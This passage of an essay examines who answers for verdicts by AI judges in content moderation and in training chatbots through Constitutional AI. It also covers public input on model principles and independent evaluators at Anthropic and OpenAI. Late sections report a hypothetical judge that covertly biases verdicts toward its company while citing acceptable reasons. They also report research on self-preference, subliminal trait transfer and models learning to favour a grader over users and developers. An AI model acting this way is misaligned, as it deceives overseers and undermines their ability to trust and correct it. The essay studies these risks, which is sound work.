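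A platform can easily create such a position by accident. Suppose it requires a moderator to confirm every removal and gives her 600 cases per eight-hour shift. She has 48 seconds for each, including opening the case and reading the rule. Since reviewers tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when they have more time, she will confirm nearly everything. If the removal of the slaughter post later causes a scandal, the log will list her as the person who approved it.

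Her signature would amount to adopting the verdict if she had read the post and its context, formed a view on whether it attacked people or only a practice, and been free to refuse. A button for refusing isn't enough to make her free. If the company questions moderators who disagree with the AI judge more than 3 percent of the time, or if refusing takes ten minutes of paperwork and confirming takes one click, most people will soon stop refusing. She also needs to know what the AI judge tends to get wrong, because otherwise she can't tell which cases need closer attention.

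One test is whether she could defend the verdict to the author without mentioning the model. If she can explain why the post shows contempt for believers, and accepts objections to that explanation as objections to her own view, the verdict is hers, and it doesn't matter much who wrote the first draft. If she can only say that the system flagged the post and she saw nothing obviously wrong, she has not adopted the verdict. If the arbitrator Jeanniot had signed a machine's award unread, he would have failed this test, but it would still have been fair to blame him, because he was free to decide the case himself.

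So absorbing blame is not always unfair, but it becomes unfair when a person's exposure to blame is much greater than her power over the result. The moderator with 48 seconds should answer for whether she did her job as the company designed it. The manager who set the quota should answer for the quota and for the verdicts that nobody had time to consider. The head of policy can sincerely defend the rule he signed without having read the post. His signature is misleading only if the platform tells the post's author that a senior employee approved the removal.

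### How far human deciders answer

Human judges do not always explain their decisions or answer for their mistakes, so it would be unfair to hold AI judges to a standard that assumes humans do. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilized. He held no hearing and appointed no lawyer for the girl, who believed she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth after she married, and sued. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that she could not recover damages from the judge, because approving the request was a judicial act and he had not clearly lacked the power to perform it.

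The usual defence of judicial immunity is that judges would decide timidly if every disappointed party could sue them. The argument is serious because nearly every case has a loser. Immunity also leaves other checks in place. Judges sign their rulings and usually give reasons in public, higher courts can reverse them, and in extreme cases they can lose their office. A typical judge is therefore highly answerable but only slightly accountable. Sometimes the state pays instead of the judge. In *Köbler v Austria* (2003), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a member state can owe compensation when its highest court clearly breaks EU law.

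Judges have immunity so that fear of lawsuits doesn't sway their rulings. With an AI judge, that fear can affect how the operator instructs the model. If a company had to pay for every unlawful post it kept but not for posts it wrongly removed, it would instruct its AI judge to remove anything doubtful. Some protection for reasonable mistakes may be sensible for the company too, as long as it still has to explain them.

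Jurors have to answer for their decisions even less than judges do. Judges have not been able to punish jurors for their verdicts since the English case of Bushell in 1670, when a court freed a juror imprisoned for acquitting two Quakers. English law also makes it a crime, with some exceptions, for jurors to reveal what they said to one another. US courts generally refuse to hear evidence about deliberations, but in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017) the Supreme Court made an exception after two jurors reported that a third had said the defendant was guilty because he was Mexican. Secrecy protects jurors from threats, but as that case shows, it can also protect a juror who decided for an unacceptable reason.

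Members of a group can each disown its decision. Pettit's voting puzzle, which made a panel of three models inconsistent, can also leave a panel of human moderators with a verdict that none of them supports. Suppose a platform removes a post only if it is about believers, expresses contempt and adds nothing to public debate. Each of three moderators thinks the post fails a different condition and meets the other two. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the panel removes the post, although all three moderators think it should stay and can truthfully tell its author so.

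Pettit's solution is to treat the panel as a body that must answer for its decisions as a whole. Some courts already work like this. The Court of Justice of the EU publishes a single judgment without dissents and keeps its votes secret, so nobody can ask a particular judge why she voted as she did, but the court as a body has given its reasons. This might suit an AI judge, with the company in the place of the court. The company would have to write reasons that it will defend, as a court does, and somebody inside the company would have to notice when those reasons make no sense.

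Under Himmelreich's definition, there is a responsibility gap only if a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. In a courtroom that person would be a named judge who had heard the parties, so a defendant loses a good deal if a model replaces the judge and nobody adopts its verdicts. On a large platform the person might well have been a contractor's employee working to a quota. A user whose post was removed would never have learned the moderator's name, and the moderator would not have been allowed to write to her. If the platform replaced that moderator with an AI judge and appointed someone with the time to read complaints and the power to restore posts, the user would have a better chance of getting an answer than before.

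## AI judges that train and oversee other AI models

The post's author could object because the platform sent her a notice, but nobody gets a notice when an AI judge grades another model's answers. Suppose the company that runs the platform is also training a chatbot, which people will ask whether slaughtering an animal without stunning it is cruel. An AI judge grades the chatbot's practice answers, and the company uses the grades to change how the chatbot replies.

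### From a written principle to a changed chatbot

1. The company writes a principle, such as "Choose the answer that is honest and less likely to demean a religious group."
2. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question. Answer A explains how long the animal may feel pain, says that this gives people good reason to call the rite cruel, and reports how believers reply. Answer B says only that communities see the matter differently.
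3. The AI judge reads the principle, the question and both answers, and picks B.
4. After many thousands of such comparisons, the company trains a scoring model on the results. This model gives any answer a number, with higher numbers for answers like those the judge picked.
5. The chatbot writes new answers, the scoring model scores them, and software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

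Anthropic introduced a version of this method in December 2022 and called it Constitutional AI, because the list of principles serves as a constitution. For each comparison, the software drew one of 16 principles at random, so the judge might prefer answer B under a principle about offence and answer A from the same pair under one about honesty. Some later methods skip the scoring model and train directly on the judge's grades.

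Suppose the judge picks the guarded answer in 70 percent of comparisons like this one. Under the formula that developers commonly use, the scores *s* satisfy

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A)),

so a probability of 0.70 means a gap of ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85, between the two scores. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving answer B rather than A by e^(0.85/β), where β is a setting that controls how strongly training holds the chatbot to its earlier habits. A chatbot that began by giving each answer half the time will give B 70 percent of the time if β is 1, 84 percent if β is 0.5, and 97 percent if β is 0.25.

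A moderate preference can therefore turn into a nearly uniform answer. If reasonable people split 70 to 30 over how frankly a chatbot should discuss the rite, and the judge reproduces that split exactly, the chatbot may still give the majority's answer almost every time. On a question like this, the value of β determines how often users hear the minority's view, though whoever chooses β probably thinks of it as a technical setting.

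The judge's reasons are usually lost at the fourth step, because the scoring model learns only which answer won. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* likens a model's training data to precedent, but precedent includes a court's reasons, which later judges use to decide how far a ruling extends. Without the judge's reasons, the chatbot could learn from B's victory to avoid the word "cruel", to avoid assessing religious practices, to avoid assessing anything people disagree about, or just to write shorter answers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of preference rankings in general. A ranking can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but it leaves out the arguments that might have brought them closer to agreement.

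### People who never see the verdict

Because of verdicts like this one, users who ask about the rite next year will get a more guarded reply. Believers have an interest in how the chatbot describes their rite to others, even if they never use the chatbot, and so do campaigners and everyone in a country about to vote on slaughter law.

None of them would gain much from an explanation of the single verdict on answers A and B. If the company trained the chatbot on a million comparisons, leaving one out would make no detectable difference. The company can reasonably owe these people a justification of the principle instead, and of how the judge applies it across many comparisons. Lazar's publicity requirement, which concerns whole decision systems, suits this case fairly well.

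Mistakes are harder to remedy once a model has been trained on them. The head of policy can restore a post in a minute, but he can't remove the effect of one verdict from a trained model. The company can add new comparisons, retrain the chatbot or change its standing instructions, all of which affect everyone's answers. Improving the chatbot in September doesn't help a student who relied on the guarded reply for an essay in March.

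### Principles, verdicts or behaviour

The written principles are the easiest thing to challenge, because the company can publish them before training begins. But almost nobody objects to a principle like "honest and less likely to demean a religious group". People start to disagree when the AI judge decides that a particular answer demeans believers, and they can't predict that decision from the published principles.

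People could ask to see a sample of verdicts instead, but verdicts without reasons would not help them much. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase in English. A longer one names the two words it can't interpret and asks for more context. A human rater preferred the longer answer because the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive. An outsider who saw only the verdict might guess that the rater valued detail, but contesting the verdict by arguing that detail is overrated would not address the rater's reason.

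The sample also has to be drawn from the subject where the errors occur. Suppose the judge misapplies the principle in 20 percent of comparisons about religion and nowhere else, and 1 percent of comparisons are about religion. The overall error rate is then 1 in 500, and a random sample of 300 verdicts has a 55 percent chance of containing no errors. A sample of 30 verdicts about religion would contain no errors only about once in 800 tries. Believers and campaigners would know to check verdicts about religion, while an auditor with no interest in the subject might not.

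Anyone who can use the chatbot can examine its behaviour. A believer can ask about a rite of her own faith, then about another faith's, and compare the replies. If they differ unfairly, she has a good complaint even if she knows nothing about the AI judge. But she can't tell whether the judge caused the difference, because the chatbot also learned from ordinary text and perhaps from human raters, so she can't say what the company should fix.

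In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. They fear that as AI judges replace human raters, the field may close off other ways to contest which values a model learns, though they did not measure this. Human raters working to a company's guidelines never had much power over those guidelines either. Still, a rater could tell a supervisor that a guideline made no sense for questions about slaughter, and some raters might have been believers.

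### Fair treatment of claims

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, two philosophers at Google, reject two common proposals for the principles AI should follow. One is that AI should do what its user intends, and the other is that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both leave too much undecided when a system affects several parties who want different things, and that neither offers the people affected a justification they could accept despite their different beliefs. They propose that AI should follow principles that come from a fair process in which everyone's claims count. They also warn that imposing one moral scheme could lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination".

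In the chatbot's case, the user has a claim to an informative answer, believers to not having their faith belittled, and campaigners to a plain statement of the evidence about pain. The company also has a claim, because it has to sell the product. A fair process would give each party a reason to tolerate the chatbot's way of answering, which is roughly what the theory of public reason requires, but it wouldn't establish whether the rite is cruel.

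Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether worries of this kind support giving the public a say in the principles. They first separate how principles are put into a model from who should choose them, two questions that people often confuse. Constitutional AI is a technique for putting principles into a model, and it works equally well whether philosophers, voters or a product manager wrote them. The technique alone is therefore no argument for or against a company's right to choose the principles.

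They then ask what exactly would be wrong if experts chose the principles alone. It is usually not that the AI claims authority over people, because a chatbot that gives a guarded answer commands nobody. The more serious charge is coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its owner, the people who set its values may be restricting what she can do, with the AI as their means. To get from this charge to a case for democratic choice, Steingrüber and Baum say, one has to defend four claims:

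1. A company can coerce users through the values it gives an AI.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Leaving the choice to experts could not prevent or justify it.

One reply to the first claim is that users can leave. If the owner can buy the meat herself or use another assistant, nobody has coerced her, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. This reply fails if one assistant becomes the standard way to shop, by law or in practice. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that keeping several differently aligned AI systems available might prevent coercion without a vote.

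The second claim rests partly on uncertainty about values. Someone who knew the right values could justify imposing them, but reasonable people disagree and nobody can settle the matter. Steingrüber and Baum note a tension here, since anyone this uncertain about values needs some reason to be sure that coercion is wrong. They also mention decision rules that experts could use despite their uncertainty. One rule scores each option under each moral view, multiplies each score by the probability that the view is correct, and adds up the results. If the company sees a 60 percent chance that the frank answer is better by 10 points and a 40 percent chance that the guarded one is better by 20, the rule favours the guarded answer by 8 points to 6. A campaigner could fairly ask the company to justify the 20-point figure.

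In a democratic process, somebody has to decide who votes and how, and people may reasonably reject those rules too. They may also agree on so little that the company still has to decide the rest. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement, public input on selected matters and safeguards against monopoly.

The reply that users can leave is partly right. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's evasiveness about religion can try another one, and probably should before complaining of domination. But the reply assumes that the alternatives differ, which is doubtful given the evidence that models from different companies share many of their mistakes. Users also have to notice what they are missing, and guarded answers seldom show what evidence was left out. Most importantly, leaving only helps users, and a believer can't leave a chatbot that other people use to learn about her religion.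 Some users also don't choose their model, such as historians who search the European Parliament's archives. Smart and colleagues mention that the Parliament uses Anthropic's models to give access to those archives, a choice it based on the company's claims about Constitutional AI.

### What companies say about their principles

Anthropic's first published constitution for Claude, in 2023, was a list of short principles, some based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The January 2026 constitution is a long essay that gives reasons for most of its guidance, and Claude uses it in training, including to rank possible answers. Where moral traditions disagree, Anthropic asks Claude to emphasize cooperation, compromise and conduct that a wide range of people could accept. This is close to public reason, but without the claim that all reasonable people must accept the result. On contested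 political topics, Claude should by default give balanced information, use neutral words and keep its opinions to itself. A judge applying this guidance to the two answers would still have to decide whether "cruel" is a loaded word or an accurate one.

The constitution addresses many of its reasons to Claude. Anthropic says it wants to explain its thinking to the model rather than simply dictate. It has asked Claude models and outside experts for comments, and plans to develop ways for Claude to express disagreement. But it did not create a formal procedure for users or religious organizations to have a principle reconsidered, so it invites objections more clearly from Claude than from the believers Claude describes.

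OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, describes how its models should behave. It ranks the instructions they receive, placing OpenAI's rules above those of developers and users. It gives reasons for many of its rules and includes worked example conversations. Under the spec, models should present the main views fairly on disputed questions, but should not pretend to be neutral about matters such as slavery. OpenAI invites public comments and decides for itself what to do with them.

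Both companies have also asked the public more directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They cast more than 38,000 votes, and about half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's version and was as capable. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively instead of refusing. The organizers kept statements that groups of participants with different opinions agreed on. That was a sensible way to look for common ground, but it would tend to drop the principles that would settle the slaughter question.

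Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024, but the experiment did not lead to regular votes. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with those that a model produced by applying the Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages of the Model Spec and declined or postponed other changes. This was closer to a test of the judge than a vote on principles, because it compared verdicts. OpenAI chose the questions and made the final decisions.

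Bell and colleagues tried to build a constitution from reasons that people had already written down. Some came from raters explaining why they preferred one chatbot answer to another, and the rest from a survey about how AI should behave in general. Raters mostly discussed whether an answer was direct and helpful, while survey respondents mentioned safety and fairness far more often, partly because raters have little reason to mention them when a model already behaves well. Language models turned these comments into principles, and software grouped similar principles and selected the most representative ones.

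In a further survey, people strongly preferred this constitution to one inferred mainly from bare preferences, both for themselves and for general use. The criteria they rated it on drew partly on Rawls's idea of public reason. But a majority's preference for one list over another doesn't show that everyone could accept either. The method also set the size of its groups by assuming that each should represent at least three survey statements, so it may lose a concern that only one or two people raise. Training models on the two constitutions made little difference to their scores on standard tests, although their answers differed in emphasis.

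Edelman and colleagues doubt that written principles can reliably convey values. They group Constitutional AI and the Model Spec as "values-as-text", and blame that approach for AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs, and for endless patching when vague principles fail in new situations. They prefer representations that record what a value is for and how it relates to others, but concede that this alternative is still mostly theoretical. Their criticism fits a list of one-line principles better than a document with long explanations. It is still a fair warning about the AI judge, because a model has more to interpret in a longer text.

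### A misaligned judge with acceptable reasons

All of this assumes that the judge tries to apply the principles it receives. It might instead favour answers that make the company that owns it look good, while always citing honesty and respect for believers, which are reasons anyone could accept. Even if the company let outsiders appeal any verdict they had seen, the judge could grant every appeal and still bias the hundreds of thousands of verdicts that nobody examined.

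A milder version of this fault is well documented. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to rate their own summaries above those written by other models or people, even when human raters saw no difference in quality. Those models are old, and a preference for their own writing is much less serious than a plot. But a judge with this preference would gradually train other models to write as it does, regardless of the principles in the constitution.

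Such a fault may be hard to find by reading the training material. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, then had it write lists of numbers with no visible link to owls. A second model trained only on those lists also came to favour owls, provided that both had started from the same base model. The result does not apply directly to judges, because a judge passes on only its choices, which carry much less information than whole texts. But it suggests that auditors should test the trained model as well as read its training material.

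The trained model may also learn to produce what the judge scores highly rather than follow the principles. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI on how models change during reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring answers. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' requests and the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership. If the constitution prescribes frankness but the judge rewards caution, more training may make the published text a worse guide to the chatbot's behaviour.

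A judge could also apply the company's principle exactly as its writers meant it, in a million comparisons, while producing only the letters A and B. It would be perfectly aligned with the company, but believers and campaigners would have no reasons for its choices and no way to object to them. Its alignment would not make the principle fair either, because, as Edelman and colleagues point out, an AI that does exactly what its company intends can still harm everyone else.

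Evidence that a judge meets the demands of legitimacy is not evidence that it is safe to train with, or vice versa. The two are still related, because testers can check verdicts against the judge's stated reasons and use complaints to decide where to look. But if the judge might be misaligned, someone has to run tests it can't anticipate, such as swapping the religion in a pair of answers or comparing the chatbot before and after training. Most of these tests require access that only the company can give.

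### What outside assessors can add

Anthropic said in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators should see the evidence and report their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

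Two reports from November show that such access can let an outside reader publicly disagree with a company's judgement on its own standard. After reading a private version of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the company's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

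METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research, shows these limits just as clearly. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, not just information in the narrow categories it had announced. To avoid helping competitors, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that it had grounds, but they can't examine most of them, much like someone who receives a verdict with only part of the reasoning. They do at least have a second opinion from a body that doesn't answer to Anthropic's managers.

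OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November 2026. Some of their work is relevant to AI judges. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to training records and versions of the model saved during the run. Apollo Research will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. An assessor who sees a model before and after a stretch of training can detect a change that nobody could infer from the constitution or the finished model.

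OpenAI's outside assessors work under different conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December, for which Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce's staff will be able to read models' raw private reasoning. OpenAI approves these staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests it made and which OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

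Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This could matter a great deal for AI judges, because a company has no need to release a model it uses only for grading. If the judge is internal, the public might learn that the chatbot it helped train is evasive about religion, but not that the judge caused the evasiveness.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access in September. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the program falls far short of this, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the program, because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. Both his criticism and his welcome seem fair. The companies currently choose their assessors and set the terms,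 and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what assessors should see or how they should report it. Anthropic adds that assessors do not reduce its accountability for its models.

These assessments concern deception, sabotage and loss of control, and none of the announced plans covers how a judge weighs criticism of religion against respect for believers. Assessors could at least run the religion-swapping test on the judge and publish how often its choice changed. The figure would reveal little about how the company builds its models, so the usual reasons for redacting results would hardly apply. Believers and campaigners would still have no say in how frankly the chatbot may speak about religion.
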